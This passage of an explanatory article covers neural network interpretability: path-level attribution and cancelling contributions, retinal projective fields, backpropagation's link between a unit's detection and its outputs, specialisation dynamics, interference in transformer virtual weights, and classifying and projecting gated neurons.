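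With a baseline of zero, the direct path from a contributes a. On the path from a through c, c changes with a at a rate equal to the current value of b, which is αb at each point on the line. This path therefore contributes the integral of −αb · a from α = 0 to 1, which is −ab/2. The two paths from b contribute b and −ab/2, so all four add up to the required total, a + b − ab.

When both inputs are 2, the direct path from a contributes +2 and the path through c contributes −2, so a's net contribution is zero even though a is fully on. An input with no connections would also have a net contribution of zero, so a researcher couldn't tell the two apart from net contributions alone.

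### Searching for the strongest paths

A real network has too many paths to check one by one. Liu and colleagues' search builds paths from the input side, one unit at a time, and keeps a list of unfinished ones. For each unfinished path, it calculates an upper bound on the value of any completed version. At each integration step, it multiplies the size of the path's product so far by the largest product available at that step in the rest of the network, then adds the results across steps. It computes those largest products at the start, in a single backward pass.

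The search always extends the unfinished path with the highest ceiling. Suppose one unfinished path has a ceiling of 0.9 and another has a ceiling of 0.4. Extending the first produces two complete paths, with contributions of 0.6 and 0.3. No completion of the second path can contribute more than 0.4, so the search can report the 0.6 path as the strongest without exploring the second. It then looks for the next strongest path.

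On a laptop, the search took 11 minutes to find the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 units. The search isn't guaranteed to stay fast on other networks, and memory also limits it. For GPT-2, storing the rates of change between one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

In a network with three hidden layers, fewer than 0.1% of the paths were enough to account for half of the change in output, compared with close to 10% of the units in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that computation is sparser at the level of paths, which is true of the proportions. The list of paths is still much longer, because the network has about 1.6 billion paths and 0.1% of them could be over a million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 units. However, it includes interactions that the list of units leaves out.

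### The active unit that contributed almost nothing

Units are often active without contributing much. In every layer of ResNet-50 that Melander and colleagues examined, contributions were concentrated in a smaller share of the channels than activations were. A unit's contribution can be small either because all the paths leading out of it are weak, for instance when the units they pass through are off, or because the paths are strong but their effects cancel.

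Liu and colleagues looked for a unit that was often active and often important, but whose activation was a poor guide to its contribution. They searched a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, which had three hidden layers of 128 units and identified more than 95% of test digits correctly. They chose h1[13], a unit in the first hidden layer. It was highly active on images of a 3 but hardly changed the network's score for "3". On images of other digits, it consistently lowered that score.

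The 16,384 paths from h1[13] to the "3" output made large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. The opposing totals were about as large as those for outputs the unit strongly affected, such as "9", whose score it raised, and "8", whose score it lowered. Several of the second-layer units that h1[13] feeds also had almost no net effect because their strong positive and negative contributions through the third layer cancelled. Other second-layer units in h1[13]'s projective field had little effect because every path through them was weak.

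Liu and colleagues had picked h1[13] because it looked unusual, so they then examined the whole first layer, for every combination of digit shown and output score. They added up the absolute values of all contributions and divided by the absolute value of the net effect. This ratio was roughly three times as large for paths as for the 128 connections into the second layer. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave nearly the same result. Splitting connections into paths could only keep the ratio the same or raise it, because splitting a number into parts never reduces the sum of their absolute values. The ratio would have stayed the same if the paths behind each connection had all had the same sign.

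Similar opposition occurred in a transformer that classifies images. Paths that ran through an attention head in an early layer and another head a few layers later had a small net contribution because its positive and negative parts were similar in size.

### Projective fields in the retina

Biologists can measure a projective field by experiment. Asari and Meister (2014), in *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells*, injected current into single bipolar cells in the salamander retina. Bipolar cells carry signals from the light receptors towards the ganglion cells, whose fibres leave the eye. A single bipolar cell could excite some ganglion cells and inhibit others, and its influence depended on the visual stimulus. Flickering light over the whole retina weakened most projections severely. When a moving pattern fell only on distant parts of the retina, about 25% of projections weakened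 and 10% grew stronger. One type of bipolar cell gained influence over one type of ganglion cell while losing influence over others. As with u in the ReLU example, activity elsewhere changed how much of a cell's signal got through.

Asari and Meister also tested whether the receptive and projective fields of bipolar cells together predict a ganglion cell's receptive field, as they would in a linear circuit. The predicted field was much too large, perhaps partly because they had measured projective fields mostly in the dark or under steady light, and receptive fields under flicker.

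Liu and colleagues analysed a model of the mouse retina, a small convolutional network fitted to recordings from 36 ganglion cells. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, which stand for cell types, so each ganglion cell receives its input along 256 (16 × 16) paths between channels. In every cell, excitatory and inhibitory paths partly cancelled. Ignoring sign, the paths' contributions added up to a median of 6.2 times the net output, and inhibition made up 45% of that total. In the cell they describe in detail, inhibitory paths became active when excitatory ones peaked, which suggests that inhibition sharpens the response instead of suppressing it constantly. These findings are about the model, whose predictions had a median correlation of 0.42 with the recorded responses, or 0.60 after a correction for noise in the recordings.

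### What depends on the baseline

Each contribution measures the effect of changing a baseline input to the actual input, so it depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes choosing a baseline as choosing what counts as the absence of a feature. A black picture is a common choice, but black pixels can be features themselves, as in a photograph of a black cat. The straight line from a black picture to a photograph also passes through very dim pictures unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's slopes may mean little there. Contributions always add up to the right total for their baseline, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual contributions are sensible.

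The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Conductance and path contributions build on Integrated Gradients, a method for crediting input pixels. In a test on 500 photographs reported in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 on a measure of attribution quality with a black baseline and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

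The results for h1[13] were steadier. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with grey, white and average-digit baselines, and the positive and negative totals changed little. The strongest paths were also mostly the same. On a few images, almost all paths changed sign. This happens if, for example, the unit's activation is 0 on the black baseline, 0.2 on the image and 0.5 on the grey baseline. The activation then rises along the line from black to the image but falls along the line from grey to the image, so each path's contribution changes sign. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, so a black image represents the absence of input more naturally for them than for photographs.

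### Credit and intervention

A unit's contribution is its share of a change that the unaltered network produces, while an intervention alters the network and records the result. The two can give different numbers even when both are exact. On the third image in the ReLU example, with a baseline where h and g are both zero, h contributes 3 and g contributes −2.25, which add up to the output of 0.75. Removing h alone lowers the output by 0.75, and removing g alone raises it by 2.25. These removal effects don't add up to the output.

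The same holds for single paths. In path patching, a researcher gives one path the baseline input while the other paths keep the real one. The effect depends on which other paths have already been switched to the baseline. For the two-input network with a = b = 2, where the output is 0, the numbers are:

| Path | Contribution | Effect when the other paths are intact | Effect when the other paths are at baseline |
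|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The product ab disappears if either input does, so the third column counts it twice and the last column omits it. The contribution splits it evenly between the two inputs. In this network, a path's contribution equals its Shapley value, which is the path's average effect over all combinations of the other paths, but that is not true of networks in general.

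This example also shows that a unit with a net contribution of zero can still affect the output. With both inputs at 2, a has a net contribution of zero, but setting a to zero would raise the output from 0 to 2. Along the line from the baseline, a raises the output over the first half and lowers it by the same amount over the second. At the end of the line, where the network actually operates, a's paths to the output do not cancel. Changing a "silent" unit such as h1[13] could likewise affect the output.

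On larger networks the two approaches often agree. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed channels from an image classifier one at a time and compared the drop in the top score with several measures of importance. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation. Activation times gradient had the highest correlation, 0.92. They attributed this to the test itself, since removing one channel at a time is much like measuring a gradient.

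Liu and colleagues tested whether the opposing effects in h1[13] were real. For each combination of digit and output score, they patched all of the unit's positive paths at once, then all of its negative paths. The output changed by close to the amounts that the contributions had predicted. The unit's strong positive and negative effects on the score for "3" are therefore real in the sense that removing either group leaves the other to determine the unit's effect on that score.

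## How does training tie what a unit detects to where its output goes?

Training links a unit's incoming weights to its outgoing weights, because the rule that changes the incoming weights depends on the outgoing ones. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams derived this rule in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985) as part of backpropagation, the procedure used to train the shape-from-shading network. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently arrived at similar rules.

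### The error signal of a hidden unit

A hidden unit has inputs x, incoming weights w, total input z = w·x + b and activation a = f(z). It feeds several other units, with weight vₖ to unit k. Suppose we already know the error signal δₖ of each of those units, the rate at which the network's error falls as that unit's total input rises.

If the hidden unit's activation rises slightly, the total in unit k rises by vₖ times as much, so the error falls at a rate of vₖδₖ through that unit. Adding up all the units it feeds gives the effect of the activation. The activation changes with z at a rate of f′(z), the slope of the activation function, so the hidden unit's own error signal is

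δ = f′(z) · (v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + …)

Raising one incoming weight raises z in proportion to the input on that connection. Training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, which gives

change in w = η · δ · x
change in vₖ = η · δₖ · a

where η is the step size, also called the learning rate. For an output unit that simply adds up its inputs, with squared error, the error signal is the target minus the output, and the backward calculation starts there.

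The units that a hidden unit feeds determine what it learns to detect, within the limits of its inputs. Every change in the hidden unit's incoming weights w is a multiple of its input x, and the downstream units set the size and sign of that multiple. After many examples, the incoming weights equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of the inputs the unit received. An input's coefficient in that sum is positive if more activation would have reduced the error on that input, and negative if it would have increased the error.

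Suppose two ReLU units differ only in their outgoing weights. Both have incoming weights of (0.5, 0.5) and no bias, and they feed one output unit, the first through a weight of +1 and the second through −1. On the input (1, 2), both have an activation of 1.5, so the output is 0. If the target is 1, the output's error signal is +1, and the outgoing weights turn this into error signals of +1 for the first hidden unit and −1 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, their incoming weights move by (0.1, 0.2) in opposite directions, to (0.6, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.3). The first unit now gives more weight to the second input, and the second unit gives more weight to the first.

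When a unit feeds several others, its error signal is the sum of their error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight, times the slope of the unit's activation function. If its outgoing weights are 2 and −0.5, and the error signals downstream are 0.3 and 0.8, its own signal is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 (assuming a slope of 1). If the second downstream signal were 1.2, the two terms would cancel and the unit's incoming weights would not change, however large the network's error. The incoming weights also don't change when a ReLU unit is off, because its slope is 0, or when all its outgoing weights are zero.

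What a unit already detects also affects where its output goes. Training increases the unit's outgoing weight to another unit, k, if the first unit tends to be active when a higher total input to k would reduce the error.

Training can match a unit's output weights to what it detects in a different way from the one a person would choose. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or with the same layout as the hand-built one described earlier, in which a hidden unit h turned on when both inputs were on. After 558 sweeps through the four cases, the trained h turned on when neither input was on, and its negative weight to the final unit kept that unit off in this case. The final unit had a bias of 6.3 and weights of −4.2 from each input and −9.4 from h. Its total was therefore positive only when exactly one input was on, at about 2.1, compared with −3.1 for neither and −2.1 for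 both.

### Why identical units stay identical

If two units in a layer start with the same inputs, incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, they have the same activation on every example and receive the same error signal. Each training step therefore changes their weights by the same amounts, and they stay identical. Together they have the same effect as one unit with doubled outgoing weights.

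Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that a network whose weights all start equal can never learn a task that requires unequal ones. They solved this by starting with small random weights, which is still the usual practice.

A difference in either incoming or outgoing weights is enough for training to separate two units. In the example with weights of +1 and −1, the outgoing weights differed. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes two trained units that have the same effect but detect different things. The network had to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. Its two hidden units both ended up inhibiting the output, and their incoming weights had the same sizes but opposite signs. On a symmetrical pattern, the weights cancelled, both units stayed off and the output was on. On any other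 pattern, exactly one unit turned on and suppressed the output. The units could separate because their random incoming weights gave them different totals, and so different slopes, on the same example.

### The balance law

For ReLU units, backpropagation also ties the overall size of the incoming weights to that of the outgoing weights, because a ReLU's slope times its total input equals its activation: f′(z) · z = a. Both sides equal z when the unit is on and zero when it is off.

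Imagine making the steps so small that training becomes a continuous movement, known as gradient flow. Leaving out biases, w then changes at a rate of δx and each vₖ at a rate of δₖa. The squared norm of a set of weights, written ‖w‖², is the sum of their squares. The two squared norms change at these rates:

rate for ‖w‖² = 2w·(δx) = 2δz = 2f′(z)z · Σ vₖδₖ = 2a · Σ vₖδₖ

rate for ‖v‖² = 2 · Σ vₖ(δₖa) = 2a · Σ vₖδₖ

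The rates are equal, so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² never changes. This is true for each example and therefore for the average over a dataset. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved it for every hidden unit in ReLU networks of any depth in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. The proof does not work for sigmoid units, because their slope times their total input does not equal their activation.

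The law is only approximate when training takes steps of finite size. In the two-unit example, the difference starts at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for both units. The step also changes the outgoing weights, to 1.15 and −0.85, and the difference becomes −0.4725 for both units. A step one tenth as large would have changed the difference by one hundredth as much.

The law makes the starting scale important. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights both start small, the difference between their squared norms starts near zero and stays there, so neither set can grow large while the other remains negligible. But if the incoming weights start with a squared norm of 9 and the outgoing weights with 0.01, the incoming squared norm can never fall below 8.99, while the outgoing weights can shrink to zero. The unit could then keep responding strongly to its inputs without affecting the rest of the network.

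Summing the law over all the units in a layer gives a similar law for whole layers. Du and colleagues tested it on a ReLU network with three layers of weights. When all three layers started equally small, their squared norms after 10,000 steps were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. In another run, the first layer's squared norm started about 9 above the second's and ended about 10 above it (55.50 and 45.65). They used plain gradient descent and left the accelerated and adaptive methods common in practice for later work.

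### The plateau before units specialise

The balance law does not describe which patterns the units come to detect. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla calculated how units that start out almost alike come to differ. They studied soft committee machines, networks whose output is the sum of their hidden units' activations. All the outgoing weights are fixed at +1, so training changes only the incoming weights. A "teacher" network with fixed weights supplied the correct outputs for random inputs, and a "student" network learned to match them.

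In Saad and Solla's main example, the student and teacher networks each had three hidden units. The teacher units' incoming weight vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, so each unit detected a different pattern. Saad and Solla tracked what the student's units detected using the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit, which is the dot product of the two units' incoming weight vectors.

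At first the student's units became alike. Each had an overlap of about 0.26 with all three teacher units, so each detected the same blend of the three patterns. The error plateaued, at about 0.02 for small step sizes. Eventually each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit grew towards 1, its other overlaps shrank towards 0, and the error fell towards zero. The random starting weights determined which student unit matched which teacher unit.

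Near the plateau, a student unit begins to specialise when one of its overlaps rises and the other two each fall by half as much. A small change like this barely changes the error, so the pressure to specialise is weak. That pressure is proportional to the existing difference between the overlaps, so the difference grows exponentially. Each tenfold reduction in the initial difference lengthens the plateau by the same amount. For small step sizes, halving the step doubles the plateau's length.

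If some of the teacher's units matter more than others, the student's units specialise one after another, starting with the most important pattern. If the student has fewer units than the teacher, each student unit matches one teacher unit but still overlaps noticeably with the unmatched ones. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that plateaus last longer when the teacher's units resemble one another. They also found that natural gradient descent, a different update rule, avoids the plateau when the step size is very small.

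Specialisation requires enough data as well as enough time. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds that the units in a committee machine with ReLU units remain interchangeable until the amount of training data passes a threshold. Just above the threshold, specialisation grows with the square root of the excess data. An earlier analysis, *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, found that specialisation begins gradually with two hidden units but suddenly with three or more. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) reports a similar threshold for attention heads.

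### How starting weights choose the specialist

An earlier study had found that sigmoid units specialise and ReLU units do not. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues got the opposite result in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) by choosing the starting weights. Their ReLU student network specialised, while their sigmoid student network spread the same pattern over several units.

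To explain this, they analysed a network with two hidden units and no nonlinear functions. Each unit forms a pathway from input to output, and the two pathways race to learn the same task. A pathway's speed depends on

√(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the relationship still to be learned and λ is the squared outgoing weight minus the squared norm of the incoming weights. This is the quantity in the balance law with its sign reversed, so it stays constant during training. With s = 1, the expression is 2 for λ = 0 and about 4.5 for λ = 4. As the faster pathway learns, it leaves less for the other to learn, which slows the other down further. If the faster one finishes before the slower one gets going, a single unit does the whole task.

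In nonlinear networks with two student units and one teacher unit, Jarvis and colleagues found that inequality between the two starting outgoing weights affected specialisation most, though the overall scale of the weights also mattered. They then made a related change to a network that compresses and reconstructs images, giving the encoder's earlier layers smaller starting weights and its last layer larger ones. After training, the network's internal units corresponded more cleanly to separate properties of the images, and its reconstruction error was about the same. But most of their evidence comes from small networks with random inputs.

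Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, isolated the effect of scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number does not change the unit's contribution to the output. Wang could therefore train eight units to match one teacher unit, varying their initial ratios of outgoing to incoming weight while keeping their initial contributions identical. When all eight started with the same ratio, they shared the task equally. When one started with a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and the other seven started with the reverse, the first learned the whole task and the others' contributions fell to zero.

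The backpropagation rule explains why. A large outgoing weight gives a unit a large error signal, and a short incoming weight vector changes direction easily. In Wang's example, the favoured unit started with an outgoing weight of about 5.66 and an incoming weight vector of length 0.022, and the other seven had these numbers swapped. For the same error, the favoured unit's incoming weights therefore turned about 65,000 times as fast as the others'. By the time that unit had matched the teacher, almost no error remained to turn the others' weights.

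The seven losing units kept incoming weights of length about 5.66, pointing in nearly their original directions, while their outgoing weights shrank to zero. They therefore stayed active without affecting the output.

Wang proved this result for a simplified setting in which the units start within 60 degrees of the teacher's direction. The imbalance was also much larger than common ways of choosing random weights produce. Weight decay, which is often used in training and steadily shrinks all weights, reduces the imbalance over time. A further experiment used two teacher units and eight student units that started in different directions. In all 20 runs, moving the favourable scale from student units 1 and 4 to units 2 and 3 changed which units learned the two patterns. Starting direction also mattered, because when both favoured units started closer to the first pattern, other units sometimes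 kept part of the second.

Wang's shared and specialised networks compute the same function after training, but whether units are shared or specialised can matter if training continues. Jarvis and colleagues trained student networks on a second task using elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects the weights most important to the first task. In a specialised student, the method could protect the units in use and leave spare ones free to learn. In an unspecialised student, all the units were equally important, so the method either protected everything and blocked new learning or protected too little and allowed forgetting.

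### How the task shapes specialisation

The structure of the data can also lead units to take on different roles. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks on data from 25 clusters. Each input was a list of 60 numbers, of which 25 indicated the cluster, another 25 were the values needed for prediction, and the last 10 were irrelevant. In each cluster, the correct output depended on a different one of the 25 predictive values. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 units, with no cluster labels, sparse connections or separate modules to encourage specialisation.

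They called a unit specialised if at least 90% of the length of its incoming weight vector lay in the two directions relevant to one cluster. They counted only active units, which they defined as the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of the total importance. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated units, with a ReLU gate in ReGLU and a Swish gate in SwiGLU.

| Type of unit | Active units | Specialised, as share of active | Specialised units driven mainly by their own cluster |
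|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

With randomised weight directions, almost no units met the standard. The percentage for ReLU is low partly because that network had many active units. It still had the most specialised units, about 610, compared with about 335 for GELU.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that ReLU units specialise early in training on a simplified version of this task if the incoming weights start random and very small and the outgoing weights start at zero. At first no error signal reaches the incoming weights, so only the outgoing weights change. Each becomes positive or negative depending on whether the unit's activation rises or falls with the target. The incoming weights then turn in the direction that strengthens this relationship. Directions that mix several clusters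 are unstable, so almost every unit ends up aligned with a single cluster, and the unit's starting direction alone determines which one. Each cluster is equally likely, so with 25 clusters, 156 units give at least a 95% chance that every cluster has at least one unit aligned with it.

A unit with specialised weights does not necessarily respond mainly to one cluster. The last column of the table gives the share of specialised units that had more than half of their total squared activation in one cluster. For GELU, this share was below 50%. A predictive value varies just as much in the clusters where it is irrelevant, so a unit that reads it can respond there too. A ReLU gate can hold the unit at exactly zero outside its own cluster, which probably explains why the share was much higher for ReGLU.

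## How much of a language-model neuron's role can be read from its weights?

Abedsoltan and colleagues could tell from a unit's incoming weights which cluster it served, because they had chosen what each input number meant. The dimensions of a language model's residual stream have no such chosen meanings. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change the individual weights but not the model's behavior. A single weight therefore reveals little about a neuron's role. The rotation would preserve the angles between weight vectors, so researchers compare a neuron's vectors with each other, with those of other neurons, and with the vectors that represent words.

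### Virtual weights between neurons

The residual stream lets every neuron in a transformer feed every neuron in later layers. Neurons in the same layer do not feed one another, since they all read the stream before any of them has written to it. The connection is direct within a token position, but a neuron's output has to pass through an attention head to reach a neuron at a later position.

The strength of a direct connection is the virtual weight, the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input vector. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and neuron A writes along (1, 2, 0). Neuron B, a few layers later, reads along (0, 3, 1), so the virtual weight from A to B is 0 + 6 + 0 = 6. Neuron C reads along (2, −1, 4), which gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and neuron D reads along (−1, 0, 2), which gives −1. If A has an activation of 0.5, it adds 3 to B's total, leaves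 C's unchanged and subtracts 0.5 from D's. A gated neuron has two input vectors, so A would have two virtual weights into it. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it (layer normalisation), so the actual effect is the virtual weight times a factor that varies with the input.

Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights in 2021 but mainly studied models without MLP layers, and reported much less success understanding the MLP layers of ordinary transformers. One difficulty is the number of virtual weights. If the residual stream has d dimensions and each layer has 4d ungated neurons, there are 4d × 4d = 16d² virtual weights between any two layers. A 50-layer model has 1,225 pairs of layers, and therefore 19,600d² virtual weights, but its MLP layers contain only 400d² ordinary weights. With 49 virtual weights for every ordinary one, training cannot adjust each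 virtual weight separately.

### Interference

Many virtual weights are therefore side effects of others. In three dimensions, for example, only three directions can be at right angles to one another. Suppose four earlier neurons each have one intended partner in a later layer, which reads along the same direction its neuron writes in. Three of the pairs can use the three axes. The fourth has to overlap with them, so let it use (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which has length about 1 and is equally close to all three axes.

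Each intended virtual weight is 1. But the fourth reader also has a virtual weight of 0.58 from each of the other three writers, and the fourth writer has a virtual weight of 0.58 to each of the other three readers. Of the 16 virtual weights, four are intended, six are zero, and six are 0.58 and connect unrelated neurons.

A bias of −0.6 in each reader prevents errors as long as only one writer is active, because an input of 0.58 is too small to overcome the bias. But if two of the first three writers are active together, the fourth reader's total is 1.16 − 0.6 = 0.56, which is higher than the 0.4 it gets when only its own partner is active. The arrangement works well only if the writers are rarely active at the same time.

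In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such connections in small networks and considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have in an ideal network with enough room. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the network's error.

In Olah and colleagues' first experiment, a network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovered them, so the only useful connections ran from each feature to itself. They trained two copies from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a second experiment, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of useful connections, useful and interference weights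 overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would have removed some useful ones and kept some interference. They present these results as preliminary, but suspect that interference is the main obstacle to reading a whole model's circuits from its weights.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case in a trained transformer. Their model had one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. To make its MLP layer easier to interpret, they trained a transcoder, which replaces the layer's 1,024 units with 4,096 units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in total.

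To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight that leads directly from "IN" to an output score raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make the predictions worse, but it usually does little damage because other paths lower the score of "utions" by more than this weight raises it.

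Turner and colleagues therefore ranked weights by effectiveness, an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without the weight. Among the weights from "IN", "T" ranked first and "E" second, and "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the top-ranked weights. Across the model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a total error of about 3.33 nats at the end of training. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample improved the predictions at least slightly. Even without interference, a model with a single layer would still have tens of millions of useful weights.

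Large weights are sometimes informative. One feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest weights promoted the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters. But another feature activated on line breaks in code, although its virtual weight from the line-break token was small. Attention excited this feature about equally on line breaks and other white space, and large negative weights from the other white-space tokens cancelled the excitation on those tokens. The feature's largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but another path almost entirely offset them, so a list of the strongest excitatory connections would not have shown how the feature worked.

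### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Researchers can compare a neuron's input and output weight vectors without deciding which of its many connections matter. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons write nearly the opposite of what they read, and suggested that these neurons might clear old information from the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) developed this kind of comparison into a classification of gated neurons.

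The classification compares a neuron's weight vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A gated neuron has three vectors: the gate vector, whose dot product with the input passes through the nonlinear function; the linear input vector, whose dot product with the input does not; and the output vector. Reversing both the linear input vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But it flips the sign of the cosine between gate and output, so that sign has no meaning by itself and the classification ignores it.

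| Class | Cosine of linear input and output | Cosine of gate and output, ignoring sign | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens one direction if the gate detects another |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens one direction if the gate detects another |
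| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens or weakens the gate's direction, depending on the linear input |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | writes a direction that it does not read |

For example, suppose a conditional enrichment neuron's gate detects that a verb is likely to come next, and its other two vectors both stand for "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron pushes the stream further towards "review" if it already points that way, and further away if it points away. A conditional depletion neuron with the same gate would do the reverse in each case.

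The threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In a stream with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is too large to be a coincidence. But at that threshold only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input direction, so a neuron that counts as enriching may write mostly new information. Gerstner and Schütze found almost no neurons whose vectors matched perfectly, and they suggest that many write something related to what they read, as when a neuron detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

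One study classified every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons wrote to a direction they also read, and the share reached 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. The last few layers had fewer neurons that wrote to a direction they read, and those often belonged to the depletion or proportional change classes. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the linear input and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

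This shift is consistent with Gerstner and Schütze's hypothesis that earlier layers add related facts to the residual stream and the last layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They planned to test this with ablations. The hypothesis probably does not hold for all transformers, since in GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates, depletion neurons mostly appear in earlier layers.

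Most gated neurons had gate and linear input vectors nearly at right angles, even though both vectors often detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents a word, a neuron with these input vectors can be strongly positive only when the input has a positive dot product with both, which is true in a quarter of the plane. If both input vectors were (1, 0), it could be strongly positive in half of the plane. Gerstner and Schütze call this use of two different vectors to detect one concept double checking. One double-checking neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well", and its highest activation in their sample was on "Oh" in a passage that continued "Oh, well".

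Another neuron in the same model, number 9634 in layer 31, shows that a neuron's class can be misleading. Its weights make it a depletion neuron for the word "again". But when "again" is a plausible next word, its gate reading is slightly below zero. Swish keeps the minus sign, which reverses the neuron's effect, so it promotes "again". The weights allow both effects, and the size and sign of the readings determine which occurs.

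### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

Cosines between a neuron's own vectors measure how its input and output are related, but not what either is about. To find that, researchers use the model's output step, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final stream with a vector for that token. Taking the same dot products with a neuron's output vector shows which tokens the neuron would promote or suppress if no later layer changed its effect. This method, called vocabulary projection, is the source of the output-based descriptions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested. It also works on input vectors, giving the highest scores to the tokens whose directions the neuron detects.

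Projection gives a clear answer when a neuron's highest-scoring tokens are all forms of one word. For a polysemantic neuron, this list can mix several topics or show none. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced ROTATE to separate the topics. It looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that score a few tokens very differently from all the others.

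The measure they use for this is kurtosis:

K = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary. The fourth power gives extreme scores a large influence, and subtracting 3 makes K zero for a bell curve. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a vector that gives ten tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a kurtosis of about 95, compared with −2 if it gave 500 tokens a score of 1.

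There is some evidence that high kurtosis indicates a single topic. Earlier research had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that promote one coherent concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared these with random neurons from the same layers and found that the median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In another OLMo model, kurtosis started close to zero and rose sharply early in training.

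ROTATE starts with a weight vector w and changes its direction, without changing its length, to get a new vector v. It adjusts v to minimise

1 − cos(w, v) − λ · log(1 + K)

where K is the kurtosis of v's token scores. The first part keeps v close to w, the last part favours a few extreme scores, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is called a vocabulary channel. The method then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again from w, so that the next channel has to use different tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues repeated this 50 times for each vector.

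Without masking, the search keeps returning to the same direction. After 20 rounds on a sample of gate vectors, the channels accounted for 78% of the vector's length with masking and 19% without it. The method is also fairly repeatable, since four runs from different random starting points produced channels that could be paired with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

Reading a neuron's ordinary projection would miss most of the top tokens in its channels. In a sample of 20 neurons from Gemma-2, 97% of the channels' top tokens ranked below the first 200 in the neuron's ordinary projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. The channels may therefore describe only clusters of related words in the vocabulary, rather than the neuron, and settling this requires evidence of how the neuron behaves.

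### Testing the channels

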